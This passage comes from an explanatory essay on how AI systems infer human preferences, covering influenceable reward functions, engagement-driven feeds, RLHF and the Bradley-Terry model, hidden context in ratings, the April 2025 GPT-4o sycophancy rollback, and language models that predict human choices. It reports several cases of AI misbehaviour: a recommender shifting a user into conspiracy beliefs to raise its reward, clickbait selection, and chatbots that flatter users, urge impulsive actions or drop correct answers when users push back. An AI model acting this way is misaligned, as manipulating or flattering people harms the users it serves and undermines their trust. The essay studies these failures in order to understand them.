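and staying is worth 10 whatever the weight. She should leave if $w$ is above 0.75. But this compares numbers from two selves on one scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves each self's unit arbitrary. If the lawyer's 12 should really count as 24 on the teacher's scale, Nadia should leave whenever $w$ is above 0.3. Her choices at either time reveal neither the weight nor the exchange rate between the scales.

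A machine that advises Nadia needs answers to these questions. It can also make its own task easier by influencing who she becomes.

### When the machine can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, model this influence by adding a changing person to the Markov decision process. The person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each step, and each state comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The machine's action $a_t$ affects both the world and the person's next state:

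$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at that moment. This is broader than a preference in the sense of an all-things-considered ranking, because beliefs, moods and temptations may also affect it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method will separate all of these from preferences.

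In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his ordinary evaluation, each showing is worth −100. Once he believes the theories, each further showing is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the machine counts Bob's evaluation at each moment, showing them for $H$ steps yields

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

which is positive from the third step onwards. The machine should therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the machine can cause a permanent switch from one to the other. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

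They compare eight answers to the question of whose reward should count:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wishes and still change the person |
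| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on improving those selves and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, so long as the machine doesn't alter how the person changes | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that works at once |
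| Privileged reward | That of one self the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to know which self that is |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Russell's earlier remedy was to count only the person's original preferences, which corresponds to the initial reward. This works for Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the machine learns his reward function, the machine will keep showing them to him, and if he later changes his mind, it will try to persuade him to believe them again.

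The initial reward can lead a machine to change the person it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. The machine encourages him to become one because he initially values that life. But becoming a poet makes him dislike it, and he rates each further step at −10. The machine keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial reward.

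A recommender that plans only one step ahead won't run slow campaigns of persuasion, but it can still influence users when the reward is immediate. It will choose clickbait, for example, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A recommender with a longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, but it would also have an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

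$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

From the policies that pass, the machine picks one where switching to another passing policy can't make some selves better off without making others worse off. This protects Bob, because his ordinary self objects to the conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could describe a man who dreads public speaking and would love it after some coaching, and the machine would have to refuse to coach him. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right answer may depend on facts about the situation that the mathematics leaves out.

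The missing fact may be what the person thinks about being changed. The nervous speaker might welcome coaching but object to deception, even if both would leave him equally confident. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't express such wishes directly, and suggest using reward functions that also score changes from one reward function to another. This would help a machine distinguish coaching from manipulation, though people's wishes about being changed may change too.

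All eight objectives fail in examples where Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the person's reward functions and how they change, so better inference alone would not solve the problem. But the examples are small and chosen to expose failures, so they don't show how often a real assistant would face such a conflict. Carroll and colleagues note that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and hope that machines can too.

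### Measuring the influence of AI systems

Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI systems influence preferences, since they think preventing that influence altogether is implausible. They represent a person as several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and propose limits on the system's influence. One restricts conflict between the layers, and another caps how much the person regrets the course of events when looking back at the end.

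The second limit has the same weakness as the final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad that someone opened his eyes, so the limit would allow his transformation. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, which would have to exclude such cases. Someone must still decide how much conflict or regret to allow. Their paper sketches a framework but doesn't test it on people.

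The experiments they cite show that platforms affect people, but most of the results aren't about preferences. One experiment changed which posts 689,003 Facebook users saw and measured the emotional words in the posts they wrote. The effect was only about one word in a thousand, and a sadder post doesn't show that its writer wants anything different.

Before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Political polarisation fell and reported well-being rose. Afterwards, these users spent less time on Facebook and put a lower price on access to it than the control group did. They may have come to want Facebook less, learned that they could do without it (a change in belief), or broken a habit.

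To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to AI assistants that give equally accurate information but recommend different things, then withdraw the assistants after several months. They would measure what people chose, what they would pay and what they thought on reflection, before the experiment and long after it. Differences that faded quickly would point to habit or mood, and differences that disappeared once everyone had the same facts and experience would point to belief. If differences lasted even after people had the same facts and experience, and appeared in all three measures, the assistants had probably changed what people wanted. Designers would still have to decide whether an AI should serve the earlier or the later preferences.

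## What systems trained on clicks and comparisons have learned

Companies already run systems that infer what people want from the routes they drive, the posts they click and the ratings they give chatbot answers. Such a system may misinterpret this behaviour because its model of human behaviour is wrong. It may also predict the behaviour accurately and still serve people badly, because the behaviour is a poor measure of what they want. A better model can fix the first problem, but more accurate prediction does not fix the second.

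### Routes in Google Maps

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has worked well for recommending routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used 110 million trips to learn a reward for each segment of road. It adjusted these rewards until they fitted the routes people had taken, then recommended the route with the highest total reward.

The 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality refers to exact matches, where the recommended route is the one the traveller took. The baseline picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For drivers worldwide, the baseline matched about 43 percent of trips and the learned rewards matched about 50 percent. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, the learned rewards raised the match rate from about 45 to 56 percent.

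Routes suit the method for several reasons. Travellers type in their destination, so the system only has to infer how they trade time against distance, hills or road surface. The road network is known, and a left turn at a given junction always leads to the same street. The system also recommends routes on the same roads where it observed the trips, so most of the ambiguity in the rewards is harmless, as it was for the commuter before the roadworks.

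The choice of human model made little difference here. The most accurate version assumed that travellers choose noisily over the next ten road segments and then take the best route. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4 percent for drivers. Giving each road segment its own reward mattered more, raising exact matches in the test cities from 45.5 to 49.3 percent under the same human model.

Some of the learned rewards aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which nobody ever closes. The system gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This reward corrects a mistake in the map, and it works as long as Google uses it only to choose routes on that map.

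An exact match also shows only that the system predicted what a traveller did. If someone takes a slow road out of habit, recommending that road counts as a match. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them were presumably following the app's own directions. Barnes and colleagues accept that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. For routes, the difference between what people choose and what they want is probably small, since drivers want to arrive and have to put up with a bad road themselves.

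### When longer visits leave people worse off

Scrolling through a social media feed has no set goal, so platforms tend to judge the feed by engagement (clicks, replies and time spent), on the assumption that people stay because they like what they see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

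Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. It also assumes that the platform wants only to make users happy, so greed can't explain the failures. Each item in the feed is worth $\bar v$ on average to the considered self, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth $W$. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, which the paper calls moreishness, the impulsive self takes the next item before the considered self can leave. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ to the considered self are then

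$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of $E[T]$ is how many items the user wants, and the second is how many more she sees after she has had enough. Each extra item reduces her net benefit by $W$. If her net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit.

Let $W$ be 1 and $\bar v$ be 2, and let the platform try four versions of the feed:

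| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremely moreish | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average visit from five items to six. One leaves the user better off and the other leaves her worse off, but a platform that records only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps increasing the feed's moreishness because visits keep getting longer, it will end up with the fourth version, and any further increase will make her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the most engaging feed always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

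Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a user may need to watch a series of long instructional videos because the platform doesn't offer a short one. Engagement is a good measure of value to users if no item strongly tempts them to keep consuming and all items are about equally valuable. Whether that is true depends on the content, and we can't tell from session lengths.

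A small survey can help. If users say they want to see five items but actually see nine, then $p/(1-p)$ is 4 and $p$ is 0.8. The platform can then decide how far to trust its much larger store of engagement data. But the calculation relies on the normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly, that the considered self's wishes are the user's actual preferences. Session lengths would be the same if the impulsive self's wishes were the actual preferences instead.

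### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

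The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological feed:

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
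| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In the audit, people slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but among political tweets the ranking favoured angry and partisan ones that people said they valued less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed makes people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore did what Twitter had built it to do, and the fault lay in choosing engagement as the goal.

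Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Choosing tweets by what people say they want may therefore make a feed more one-sided, and anyone who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents will have to justify that by something other than readers' stated wishes.

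The simulated feed chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study covered only single moments, so it can't show how either feed would affect people over months.

### Turning comparisons into scores

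Companies that train chatbots often collect a more deliberate signal than clicks by asking raters to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses $a$ and $b$ have scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, a rater picks $a$ with probability

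$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with the rationality parameter $\beta$ set to 1. For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice.

Suppose the model scores response X one point above response Y, which implies a 0.73 probability that a rater will pick X. If the rater picks X, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to 0.27. If the rater picks Y, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. The two adjustments balance when raters choose X 73 percent of the time. For a single pair of responses, then, the gap depends only on the share $s$ of raters who pick X, and it settles at $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$.

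A neural network trained on many pairs can also score responses that nobody has compared, which makes it useful for training a chatbot. But the formula treats all raters as one person whose choices vary at random, so under the formula a close vote means that the two responses are nearly equal in value. The vote may instead be close because raters want different things.

### What the votes leave out

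Let 60 percent of raters slightly prefer X, which is worth 1 unit more to them than Y, and let 40 percent strongly prefer Y, which is worth 10 units more to them than X. For now, assume the units mean the same for everyone and that all raters pick what they prefer. X wins 60 percent of the votes, so its score settles above Y's by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

However, Y is worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ units more on average. If the majority felt strongly and the minority slightly, X would be worth 5.6 units more on average, but the votes and scores would be the same.

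Raters who sometimes pick the response they like less would reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. If everyone followed the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the majority would pick X only 73 percent of the time, because they only slightly prefer it. X's share would then fall to 44 percent, and Y would come out ahead by 0.25. But the choices would still not distinguish between very strong preferences, because a rater who values Y 10 units more than X and one who values it 1,000 units more would both pick Y almost every time.

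*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college, using feedback from mostly well-off customers who prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. Hidden context can also be a rater's mood, or instructions given to only some raters.

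Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the reward model ranks responses by a known voting rule, the Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the others. The order of two responses may therefore depend on which other responses are in the data. For example, if only X and Y are compared and most raters prefer X, X ranks higher. If a third response, Z, is added, and the majority ranks the three X, Y, Z while the minority ranks them Y, Z, X, then Y ranks higher than X whenever the majority is smaller than two thirds.

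| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters still prefer X to Y and nobody likes Z best. Adding Z happens to help the minority who felt strongly, because their preference for Y over X counts as stronger when they rank another response between the two. A different third response could have had the opposite effect.

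Raters can exploit this. If the majority pretends to prefer Z to Y, the averages become 60 percent for X, 40 for Y and 50 for Z, and X wins again. So people who know their votes will shape a chatbot may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The ordinary method does rank responses by their average value in some cases, for example when hidden context affects all responses in the same random way, as it would if raters were equally unreliable about everything. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, however many there are, so information about the strength of people's preferences has to come from some other kind of data.

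### Giving each response a range of scores

A reward model can at least be used to detect that context is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues use distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that raters may be judging the response by different standards. The method also estimates $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from hidden context.

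They tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The reward models weren't given information about which half a comparison came from. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

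They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
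| Distributional, combined data, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score comes from the bottom of a response's range, so a response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other scores badly. This rule produced the improvement, since with average scores the distributional model ranked harmful responses higher more often than the ordinary one did. The designers decided that a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one; they didn't infer this from the raters' votes. The test also covered only how reward models score prepared pairs, which is easier than training a chatbot on the scores.

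### Why the data don't say how to combine people

Every alternative to the Borda count also has some such defect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule should give a consistent group ranking whatever people's own rankings are. It should put X above Y if everyone does. It should not let one person dictate the result. And its ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition the Borda count broke when Z was added.

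Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities avoids it by using the strength of people's preferences, but it needs a common unit for comparing strength between people. In the example of X and Y, the minority's 10 units counted ten times as much as the majority's 1 unit. If the minority uses bigger numbers for the same feelings, their 10 should count as 1, and X becomes the better response on average by $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. As with Nadia's two selves, choices don't show how to convert one set of units into the other, so someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

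Chatbot companies that release one model for everybody have to choose a single default for people with different preferences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and acknowledges that a single default "can't capture every preference". A separate model for each user would solve part of the problem, since one person's preference for short answers needn't affect anyone else. It wouldn't help when an answer affects third parties, or when users reward a chatbot for something that is bad for them.

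### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

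The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Most of the checks before release gave good results. OpenAI tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it based on the users' reactions. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a trial that counts those clicks will make flattery look like an improvement.

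### How approval turns into flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias in raters' choices can grow during training. In the standard formulation, the developer maximises the learned score while keeping the chatbot close to the model it started from. The ideal result for a prompt $x$ multiplies the original probability of each response $y$ by an exponential of its score:

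$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a starting model agrees with users' false beliefs 30 percent of the time. If agreeing responses all score 1 point higher than corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\eta}$. The trained model agrees 54 percent of the time with $\eta = 1$ and 90 percent of the time with $\eta = 3$. If the starting model agrees 1 percent of the time, the rate rises to about 3 percent with $\eta = 1$ and 17 percent with $\eta = 3$.

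Checking average scores isn't enough to rule this out. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10 percent, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, so light optimisation makes agreement rarer. But at $\eta = 1$, the exponential gives agreeing responses an average weight of about 6.4 and corrections a weight of about 2.7, so agreement becomes more common.

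Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to raters who favour responses that agree with the user. In their experiments such differences were common, and they shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up tried. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the scores of agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level. They prove that, of all trained models that meet this condition, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and treat the raters' preference for agreement as an error, although the raters' choices don't show that it is one.

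### Sycophancy that comes from elsewhere

Preference training can't fully explain sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released chatbot. They used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability a model gave to each answer.

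How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's suggestion shifts it and how confident it was beforehand. For example, a suggestion that lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. A trained chatbot may therefore change its answers less often than the base model simply because it was already more confident, so Yao and colleagues measured the two separately.

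They found two behaviours with different origins. The first is shifting towards an answer suggested in the prompt, for example by "I think the answer is B". Even base models do this, and they shift more when the suggestion comes from a professor than from someone described as unreliable. They presumably learned this from text written by people, who also tend to trust professors. The second is changing an answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Base models mostly keep their answers, while every later version changes them more often than the base model it came from.

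Some of those later versions had been trained only to imitate good responses, and not yet on comparisons. So training on comparisons can't be the only reason chatbots give in, though it may make the problem worse. When the objection also named another answer, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than reconsidering the evidence. The models were fairly small and the questions all had set answers, so the results may not apply to the largest chatbots or to personal advice.

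### When people prefer the flattering answer

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts show why ratings are a weak guide here. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who used a sycophantic chatbot rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

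A reward model trained on these ratings would correctly predict that people approve of flattering advice, but it is harder to say whether they prefer it, all things considered. Some participants might have changed their minds after hearing the other side of the story, and others might have been glad to be told they were right and not wanted to know more. The other person in the conflict also had an interest in the outcome but gave no ratings.

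The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI admitted putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback. If the GPT-4o reward model predicted thumbs-up clicks accurately, collecting more clicks would only have made it better at rewarding flattery. OpenAI could instead have asked the same users weeks later whether the advice had helped. That would catch advice people came to regret, but it would miss someone who fell out with a friend at a chatbot's encouragement and was still pleased about it.

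## Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but it is built on a language model that has already learned to predict a huge amount of human writing. Some researchers think this earlier stage, pretraining, has taught models what people value, so inferring those values from behaviour is largely no longer a problem.

*No, alignment isn't solved*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, quotes several people who hold something like this view. In 2019, Russell and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values. Prominent systems at the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has noted that it wasn't clear how to teach such a system human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso,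 who quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, says that pretraining on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

An earlier post, *Alignment by default*, gave the idea only about a 10 percent chance of working, but still rated it above many elaborate proposals, including variants of inverse reinforcement learning. GPT-4 follows directions and stays within moral limits fairly well. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* takes this as evidence that human values are easier to specify than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, had suggested. Barnett doesn't claim that this makes it easy to build a machine that cares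 about those values.

### What text contains that behaviour lacks

Books about chess identify mistakes that a bare record of the moves doesn't mark. Annotators put question marks beside blunders, players write that they missed a threat, and a father explains that he lost to his six-year-old on purpose. People also write about doughnuts they wish they hadn't eaten and jobs they took to please their parents. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when people call something a mistake, a temptation or what they really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't supply these judgements.

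A language model can also estimate prior probabilities for the three explanations of the chess player's moves, based on how people usually describe someone who loses a game.

This doesn't refute the theorem, since writing is behaviour too. A player who writes "I blundered" may have wanted to lose and be hiding it. To infer her aims from her words, designers have to assume that what people call mistakes mostly are mistakes. But that one assumption covers most areas of life, and few people would dispute it as a general rule. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough, and language models are the most promising way so far to achieve this.

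The assumption covers only the opinions people already have. Some alignment researchers use "human values" to mean what people would want after much more reflection than anyone has done, and no text records that.

### Centaur and the prediction of choices

If language models have learned how people err, they should predict people's choices well. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into plain English. They then trained Llama further to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far, and called the resulting model Centaur.

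They tested it on the 10% of participants held out from training, using the same penalty as for reward models, $-\ln P$. The last column converts the average penalty back into a probability.

| Predictor | Average penalty | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, built for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

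Llama, which was trained mainly on text, performed nearly as well as models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option task.

Predicting a person's next choice can be easier than it looks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Halfway through, the odds swap without warning. A rule that repeats the player's last choice predicts most moves correctly, but when it plays the game itself, it never adapts to the swap. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted players' choices less well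 than Centaur but adapted more convincingly.

The player in that comparison was simulated, but Namazova and colleagues used human data for another game. They found that Centaur's own play did not show the main effect the game was designed to measure, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in the same game.

Other critics suspected that Centaur's predictions rely on patterns in past choices and not on the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid the content of what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned, so past choices alone don't explain their success. But the models transferred poorly to experiments outside the training data, where only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the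 extra training.

Oh and Gobet say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and are useful mainly for estimating how predictable people are. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about whether Centaur's success shows that it works like a human mind.

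Even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't be enough to infer preferences, because it would be in the same position as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Centaur's extra training rewards it for predicting what people did, whether or not they were right to do it. So if language models supply the missing assumptions, those assumptions have to come from people's written judgements about choices, and predicting the choices well doesn't prove that a model has the assumptions.

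### Models that expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested prediction and interpretation separately. They first asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were.

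They then gave the models 47 cases in which someone chose one set of objects over others, and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. People also tend to interpret others' actions as rational, even though people often act irrationally.

This is good evidence that models have learned how people interpret each other, but that may not be enough to infer preferences. GPT-4o had learned the false human assumption that people choose well, and an assistant that assumes this will take too many of their mistakes for preferences. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be part of the cause, because editors remove errors from books and articles before models learn from them.

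Those models date from 2024, but more recent training seems to make one part of the problem worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the assistants that developers made from them, using data collected from 208,021 participants. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

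One possible reason is that rewarding assistants for correct reasoning overwrites what the base model had learned about human biases. Users therefore get the version that is worse at predicting their mistakes. But extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions, even on new tasks, so further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people.

### Simulating a thousand people

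An assistant also has to know what a particular person wants. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then imitated each person in answering 150 questions from a standard social survey. The researchers removed the person's own answers to these questions from the model's input.

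| Basis for the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats a better-known figure from an earlier version of the study, in which the simulations reproduced people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer scores $59.3/79.5$, or 75 percent, on the same measure in the current version. Adding the interview raises the score to 87 percent, and adding both the interview and the survey, to 92 percent.

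Demographic facts added almost nothing to predictive accuracy. Binz and colleagues likewise found that giving a model a participant's age, nationality and education hardly changed how well it predicted that participant's choices. A model apparently needs people's own accounts of themselves to predict how they differ from the typical person.

Even those accounts didn't help with the economic games, where players made decisions such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, and those based on demographics by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most.

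Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If a woman describes herself as generous in an interview but keeps the money in a game, her description and her choice point to different preferences. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have described the person she would like to be. A more accurate simulation would reproduce both her description and her choice, but the designers would still have to decide which preference to serve.

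### Preferences the user hasn't mentioned

Users rarely list everything they care about, so an assistant needs to know what to ask. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which GPT-4o plays a user with a question and one to three hidden preferences. For example, the user might ask for restaurants in Mumbai without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. The assistant can ask up to ten questions, which the simulated user answers truthfully. After each answer, the assistant makes a recommendation, and GPT-4o also judges whether it satisfies all the hidden preferences.

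Success rates ranged from 32 to 98 percent across this task, a summarising task and the game of 20 Questions, and generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose. In the Mumbai example, GPT-4o-mini asked about diet in its third question, while a small Qwen model asked about regions and festivals first and didn't ask about diet until its fifth. The assistants were small models that are now out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

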